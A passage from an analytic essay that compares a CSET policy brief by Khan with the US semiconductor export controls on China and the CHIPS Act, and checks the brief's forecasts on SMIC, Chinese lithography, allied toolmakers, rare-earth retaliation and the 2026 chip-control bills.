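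BIS also avoided the narrow wording that Khan had complained about in the December 2020 restrictions on SMIC. The new rule listed certain advanced tools that needed a licence for any destination in China. It also required a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help make chips at a fab that was over the limits. An exporter who didn't know whether a fab was over the limits could need a licence too. Khan had suggested much the same test for tools that work at several nodes. Allen thought the rule was meant to put SMIC's 14 nm production line out of business.

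These similarities are weaker evidence of influence than they might seem. The presumption of denial was an established licensing policy, and the Trump administration had already shown that the foreign direct product rule could be effective. The change in transistor structure was an obvious threshold to anyone who knew the industry. Khan and his colleagues were also in the government, so they could have arrived at the same design again without anyone consulting the brief.

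The rule differed most from the brief on AI chips. BIS required a licence to sell any buyer in China a chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials would presume against granting one. According to Allen, this applied even to an American company running a data centre there. Chips for games consoles stayed on sale because they don't need such fast connections. BIS expected the new chip controls to produce about 1,600 licence applications a year, compared with 50 for the listed equipment, so this part of the rule was also likely to affect the most transactions.

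Allen argued that refusing only military buyers, as Khan had proposed, had already failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. Khan had cited the same episode to show that controls are useless when China can make a substitute. Both explanations can be true, but Allen's does more damage to Khan's proposal because it suggests exporters cannot reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones.

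When news of the Nvidia restrictions came out in September 2022, critics raised the same objection as Khan and Flynn, that a ban would send civilian buyers to Chinese chipmakers. Allen answered that the rest of the rule prevented this. Chinese fabs could not buy the machines to make competing chips, and the foreign direct product rule closed a gap Khan had pointed out by stopping Chinese designers from having them made at TSMC. The administration thus used the equipment controls Khan favoured to support a chip ban he had opposed. The two histories do not record whether he had changed his mind or lost the argument, but his colleagues were clearly not simply following the brief.

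The restrictions on Americans' work were new too. US law already required Americans to get a licence to support foreign nuclear or missile programmes, but usually only when they knew they were doing so. BIS now gave notice that helping a Chinese fab make advanced chips could contribute to such weapons, so Americans would need a licence even if they couldn't tell what the chips were for. This covered shipping or servicing foreign-made machines as well as American ones. Estevez said he was after the people who made decisions and worked on the production lines, not "the billing clerk". Khan had hoped to prevent such servicing by controlling technical data, but BIS went further and restricted the engineers.

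### Acting before the allies

Khan had written that governments should apply controls only together with every other producing country. BIS described its new controls as unilateral and said it would replace them if an international export control group adopted controls of its own.

For some of the equipment, this was less of a departure than it sounds. Estevez said that only American companies made the 11 or so tools on the new list. If so, the United States could meet Khan's condition for those tools by itself. Estevez admitted that ASML or Tokyo Electron could eventually develop competing tools, the danger Fuller had described, but he expected a deal with their governments before then. But the ban on supplying advanced Chinese fabs also covered kinds of machines that foreign companies already sold, and those companies could take the business until the allies joined the controls.

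Estevez defended the decision to go first with the phrase "skin in the game", which also appears in the brief. Khan had used it for the American sacrifices that he thought would win over the Dutch and Japanese. Estevez said that the allies kept asking for American "skin in the game", and that the rule was a "down payment". The shared phrase is weak evidence that the brief influenced him, because it is common and he attributed the demand to the allies. Khan also expected the countries to make their sacrifices together, while Estevez was describing an American sacrifice made before any other country had promised one.

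The Dutch and Japanese governments had been reluctant during months of talks, but negotiations sped up after the rule came out. In January 2023 Sullivan met separately with his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in Washington, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to impose controls. Khan's lithography controls needed both countries' participation, although he had hoped for a larger forum.

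Chhabra later said that moving first had often shown allies that Washington was serious. The timing supports him, but it doesn't show that the allies were responding to American sacrifice. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep China from developing military AI, but could also accept lost sales more easily than a conflict with the United States. That sounds more like pressure than reciprocity. The agreement was incomplete, since the three governments still disagreed about which companies and tools to cover and whether engineers could service machines in China.

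### The CHIPS Act

The case for influence is much weaker for the CHIPS Act, because Congress had acted before the brief came out. In 2020 members introduced the CHIPS for America Act and the American Foundries Act, and Congress put provisions from both into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. That act authorised the grants that Khan then urged Congress to fund.

In 2021 the Senate took up the Endless Frontier Act, a bill to fund research on new technologies, sponsored by the Democrat Chuck Schumer and the Republican Todd Young. Biden's officials worked to combine it with funding for the chip grants. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace history, the resulting bill included $52.7 billion for the chip industry, along with funding for worker training and regional technology hubs. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo led the administration's effort to get the 60 votes the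 bill needed in the Senate. The argument about competing with China persuaded some Republicans, and Mitch McConnell, their Senate leader, voted for the bill after a last-minute briefing by officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Other Republicans were not persuaded, including Tom Cotton, who thought the bill distracted from military spending. Biden signed the bill on 9 August 2022.

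The bill had strong support for reasons unrelated to CSET. The chip industry was lobbying for public money, and in 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association had asked for an extra $3.4 billion a year for chip research alone. Then a worldwide shortage made chips an urgent concern for a wider public. By May 2021, Bown reported, buyers were waiting 18 weeks for chips, four weeks longer than at the previous peak. Car factories stood idle, and makers of fridges and washing machines could not fill their orders. For a member of Congress with a car plant in the district, the shortage was probably a more pressing reason to vote for the bill than the risk of a backdoor in a foreign chip.

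Parts of the Act resemble the brief. The Act included a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories, and Khan had proposed a credit of this kind alongside the grants. Companies that took grants also had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, though they could expand some production of older chips. Khan had also wanted to prevent new foreign-owned fabs in China, but by refusing them equipment. The Act did not include his most unusual spending proposal, which was to compensate toolmakers through research funding.

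## Have the brief's forecasts held up?

Khan's forecasts depended on conditions that governments only partly met. He assumed that every country making the controlled equipment would join the controls, and that the controls would block exports of ArF immersion machines and cover the know-how to repair machines already in China. The October 2022 rule could not meet these conditions by itself, because the immersion machines came from the Netherlands and Japan.

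Japan's restrictions took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. ASML could keep delivering under existing licences until the end of that year, so Chinese fabs had more than a year's notice. The Dutch rules also required a licence for immersion machines instead of banning them, and didn't cover two older models until September 2024.

In December 2024 BIS tried to close some of the gaps. It restricted 24 more kinds of equipment, along with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and extended the foreign direct product rule to more equipment made abroad. But BIS exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important foreign suppliers, so their own governments still had the main control over those exports.

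### China's fabs

Khan predicted that China's capacity below the chosen threshold would "freeze in place or even shrink". He also speculated that Chinese fabs might be unable to keep their 14 nm or even 28 nm lines running once imported machines began to break down.

SMIC's technology advanced instead. In early 2020, its most advanced chips were 14 nm, and they brought in 1.3 percent of its revenue. In September 2023, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a 7 nm SMIC processor in a new Huawei phone. In December 2025, it found a newer SMIC process that packed transistors more tightly, though still much less tightly than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

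Khan's narrower forecast, that Chinese fabs could not get beyond 7 nm without EUV machines, has held up better. SMIC has only slightly passed that limit. It prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with immersion machines, which takes longer and produces more defects. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's most advanced AI chips came out working, up from 20 percent a year earlier. That June, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The controls seem to have kept advanced production small and expensive, but they didn't stop it.

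SMIC's recent results are weaker evidence on this than the headlines suggest. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. SMIC's co-chief executive credited demand for AI-related chips, but the ones he listed were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Fabs can make most of those on older processes, and Khan never expected the controls to stop that.

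The freeze forecast has mostly not had a fair test, because China kept buying machines. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, put China's spending on chip equipment at about $28 billion in 2022 and almost $50 billion in 2024. Khan had seen signs of stockpiling before he wrote the brief, and in an endnote he described how it could weaken export controls. He cited a CIA estimate that by 1986 the Soviet Union had acquired more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 fabs. The CIA thought the Soviet Union, then eight or nine years behind, would have fallen another decade behind without Western technology. Khan thought stricter enforcement could have made those controls succeed, and the same can be said of the controls on China after 2022.

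Still, the delay counts against the strategy as well as the governments. Khan planned for the possibility that the Dutch would refuse to join, but not for them joining late, after months of public negotiation from which any Chinese chipmaker could tell what to buy before the controls began.

### Lithography and other tools

CSET estimated that China would not develop commercial EUV machines for at least a decade and might never do so, although Khan added that "a surprise is possible". The decade ends in 2031, so the forecast is still open. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. It could generate EUV light. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

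China's prototype EUV machine had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Even a working chip would not disprove the forecast, which concerned commercial machines. ASML sold its first EUV machine in 2010 and needed another ten years to make the technology viable for mass production. Chinese engineers may be quicker, since they know the design works and some helped build it, but they would have to be much quicker to prove CSET wrong.

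China has made more progress with immersion machines, though later than it planned. Khan cited reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment would deliver one suitable for 28 nm chips in 2021 or 2022, and warned that a commercially usable machine can come years after a prototype. In July 2026, Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use. James found that the planned output is about five a year, while ASML makes 130. At that rate, Chinese fabs will rely for years on the ASML machines they already own, and on ASML's engineers to service them.

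Khan expected China to do better outside lithography, and it has. By James's account, Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and film deposition. KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, so outselling it in those categories is easier than it sounds. Even so, Chinese companies have made considerable progress since 2019, when they had 1 percent of the fab equipment market.

The brief makes two forecasts about Chinese toolmaking as a whole that are hard to reconcile. Khan first predicted that controls would set the industry back, because foreign companies would stop opening research sites in China, Chinese engineers would have fewer foreign machines to copy, and toolmakers would lose local customers as advanced fabs closed or went unbuilt. He later wrote that China might respond by speeding up its efforts, with more subsidies, recruitment and hacking. The second forecast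 has proved better. The first depended on the fabs no longer growing, but they grew, which gave Chinese toolmakers more customers and gave those customers a new reason to choose them.

### Sales by allied companies

Khan forecast that American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would have a short-term fall in revenue followed by "only minimal" long-term losses, but the fall did not happen. When he wrote, the five largest toolmakers each got between 15 and 29 percent of their revenue from China. In 2024 China bought $38 billion of equipment from the same five, according to an October 2025 report by the House committee on competition with China. This was 66 percent more than in 2022 and about 39 percent of their combined sales.

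The toolmakers' success doesn't confirm Khan's reasoning. He expected other countries' fabs to place the orders that Chinese fabs no longer could, but Chinese fabs placed more orders. A better test may be starting now. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026 (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), down from more than a third in 2024. Orders from elsewhere have grown, but largely because of the boom in AI chips, so it would be hard to identify any that had moved from China.

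Khan was too pessimistic about chip companies when he warned that broad controls on chips could do them irreparable harm. The United States later barred Nvidia from selling its best products in China, but the company's revenue still rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, because of demand that few people foresaw. The ban was also much narrower than the complete halt to chip sales that Varas and Varadarajan had modelled, so their estimate of the damage remains untested.

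### New fabs in the United States

Khan predicted that companies would build new fabs in the United States and allied countries "instead of China". They built them in both.

Three companies with large awards under the CHIPS Act show how far production has moved:

| Company | CHIPS Act award | Advanced production in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | 4 nm chips in Arizona since late 2024 |
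| Intel | $7.9 billion | 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona since 2025 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | A delayed fab in Texas, which it had planned to open in 2024 and put back to 2026 |

The Arizona plant that Khan called small is now the first part of a site on which TSMC plans to spend $165 billion. In October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there, so American designers can now have advanced chips made in the United States, which they couldn't in 2021. But TSMC introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first, and AI chips made in Arizona have had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Losing access to Taiwan would still stop most of Nvidia's production.

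The export controls probably had little to do with these fabs. TSMC's first Arizona plant predated the controls, and the later expansion followed subsidies, tariff threats, the AI boom and customers' worries about a war over Taiwan. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted the unpaid part of Intel's award into shares, making the government owner of about a tenth of the company. Khan had not proposed public ownership.

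### Retaliation

Khan considered three kinds of Chinese response: restrictions on raw materials, a faster push for self-sufficiency, and penalties on foreign companies. He wrote of the penalties that "drastic action by China is unlikely," because they would drive foreign companies and their know-how out of the country. China has used them anyway, though selectively. In May 2023, for example, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American memory maker Micron.

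Khan examined gallium more closely than any other material and rated the risk as "only moderate". Most chips use silicon wafers instead, the United States got only half of its gallium from China, and producers elsewhere appeared to have spare capacity. American tariffs were also giving buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

China began requiring licences for gallium exports in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its new equipment rules, China banned gallium sales to the United States. Prices outside China rose sharply, but there was no widely reported halt in chip production. "Moderate" was therefore about right for the effect on fabs. Khan was less accurate about how quickly other suppliers would step in. In October 2025 the American, Australian and Japanese governments were still only agreeing to support a new gallium plant in Western Australia.

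Rare earths did far more damage. Khan reported that the United States imported all the rare earths it used, 80 percent of them from China, and that China processed virtually all of the world's mined supply. He didn't rate the danger, but he noted some grounds for optimism. After China briefly curbed exports in 2010, its share of mining had fallen from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018, and American refineries might open from 2022.

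They did not open in time. In April 2025 China required licences to export seven rare earths in response to American tariffs, and some car factories had to stop work for lack of magnets. In October it announced much wider rules, similar in effect to America's foreign direct product rule, that covered goods made abroad with even traces of Chinese rare earths.

The United States eased its chip controls each time. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip design software to China, a measure Khan had treated as a fallback, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal on rare earths. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip designed for the Chinese market, were part of the same deal. In November China suspended its October rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended for a year its rule extending the Entity List to companies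 majority-owned by listed ones.

Khan had been willing to give up the stricter controls if China ended its chip subsidies. China instead obtained concessions by restricting rare earth exports and then relaxing the restrictions. Khan evidently came to see American rare earth supply as an urgent problem. His *How to Implement an Operation Warp Speed for Rare Earths*, which IFP published in October 2025, called for a coordinated government effort to secure that supply.

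### Did the controls defeat their own purpose?

The main objection to the strategy is that if China cannot buy foreign machines, it will learn to make them, and the United States will lose both the sales and the leverage it meant to preserve. The Treasury took this view in the Biden administration's internal debate. ASML, which has sales at stake, also argues that the latest proposals in Congress would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

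Supporters of the controls reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and published targets for domestic production in 2015, long before the Dutch held back any EUV machines. Industry observers quoted by Ma called the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, relaxing the controls now would not restore China's earlier dependence, but the controls may have helped make the shift irreversible in the first place.

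Khan's subsidy figures help separate the two claims because they show how little of the early money went to equipment and materials. China was trying to make its own chips, but mostly with other countries' machines, and fab managers had little reason to risk a production line on an untried Chinese tool until the controls gave them one. Reuters reported that by late 2025 Chinese officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The objection that the controls made China try harder and sooner is therefore probably correct for toolmaking.

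Selling China the machines would not necessarily have kept it dependent. An imported lithography machine can print chips for well over a decade, and China need not import any chip the machine prints. Unrestricted sales would have preserved a market for ASML but ended China's dependence on foreign chips, which mattered more to Khan. The objection applies more strongly to banning chip sales, as Khan and Flynn had warned in 2020.

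The controls on chipmaking machines have delayed China, and its slow progress in lithography suggests that the delay is several years. Whether this outweighs the controls' drawbacks depends on how the United States and its allies used the time, and on how much a lead in AI during those years turns out to matter.

### The controls in late 2026

American policy has moved towards allowing the AI chip sales that Khan once favoured but has since backed away from. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more capable version of the H100 that officials had rushed to block in 2022. The Commerce Department published the rule in January 2026, according to Senator Jim Banks (2026), a Republican who has sponsored several bills on chip exports. It allows sales case by case. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s, Faisal reported, though it earned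 $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

Khan argued against such sales in two reports for IFP, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* in October 2025 and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* that December. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell is the one after it.) He was concerned that exports would shrink the American lead in computing power for AI. In the brief he had been willing to restrict AI chips only for buyers found to be using them dangerously, but by 2025 he objected to the amount of computing power China would gain, whoever bought the chips.

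Smuggling has made it harder to distinguish between buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

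The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed the same day to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, but Congress has yet to vote on the final package. Faisal summarised the terms:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also deals with Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centres, the cloud computing gap for which Khan had not found a legal instrument.
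- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Khan had proposed only reports of sales and resales.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The MATCH Act comes closest to the brief's proposals. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) explained that it covers immersion machines and support for those already in China. Khan had proposed cutting off both almost six years earlier. An earlier version of the bill would have banned servicing outright and put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Negotiators softened the bill to let ASML service restricted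 machines with American permission.

The MATCH Act's method is further from the joint agreement Khan wanted, since Congress would set a deadline and then impose American rules on any ally that missed it. Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but Dutch opposition is more awkward. The Dutch parliament has written to Congress asking it to reconsider, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise" and is seeking support from other European governments (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).
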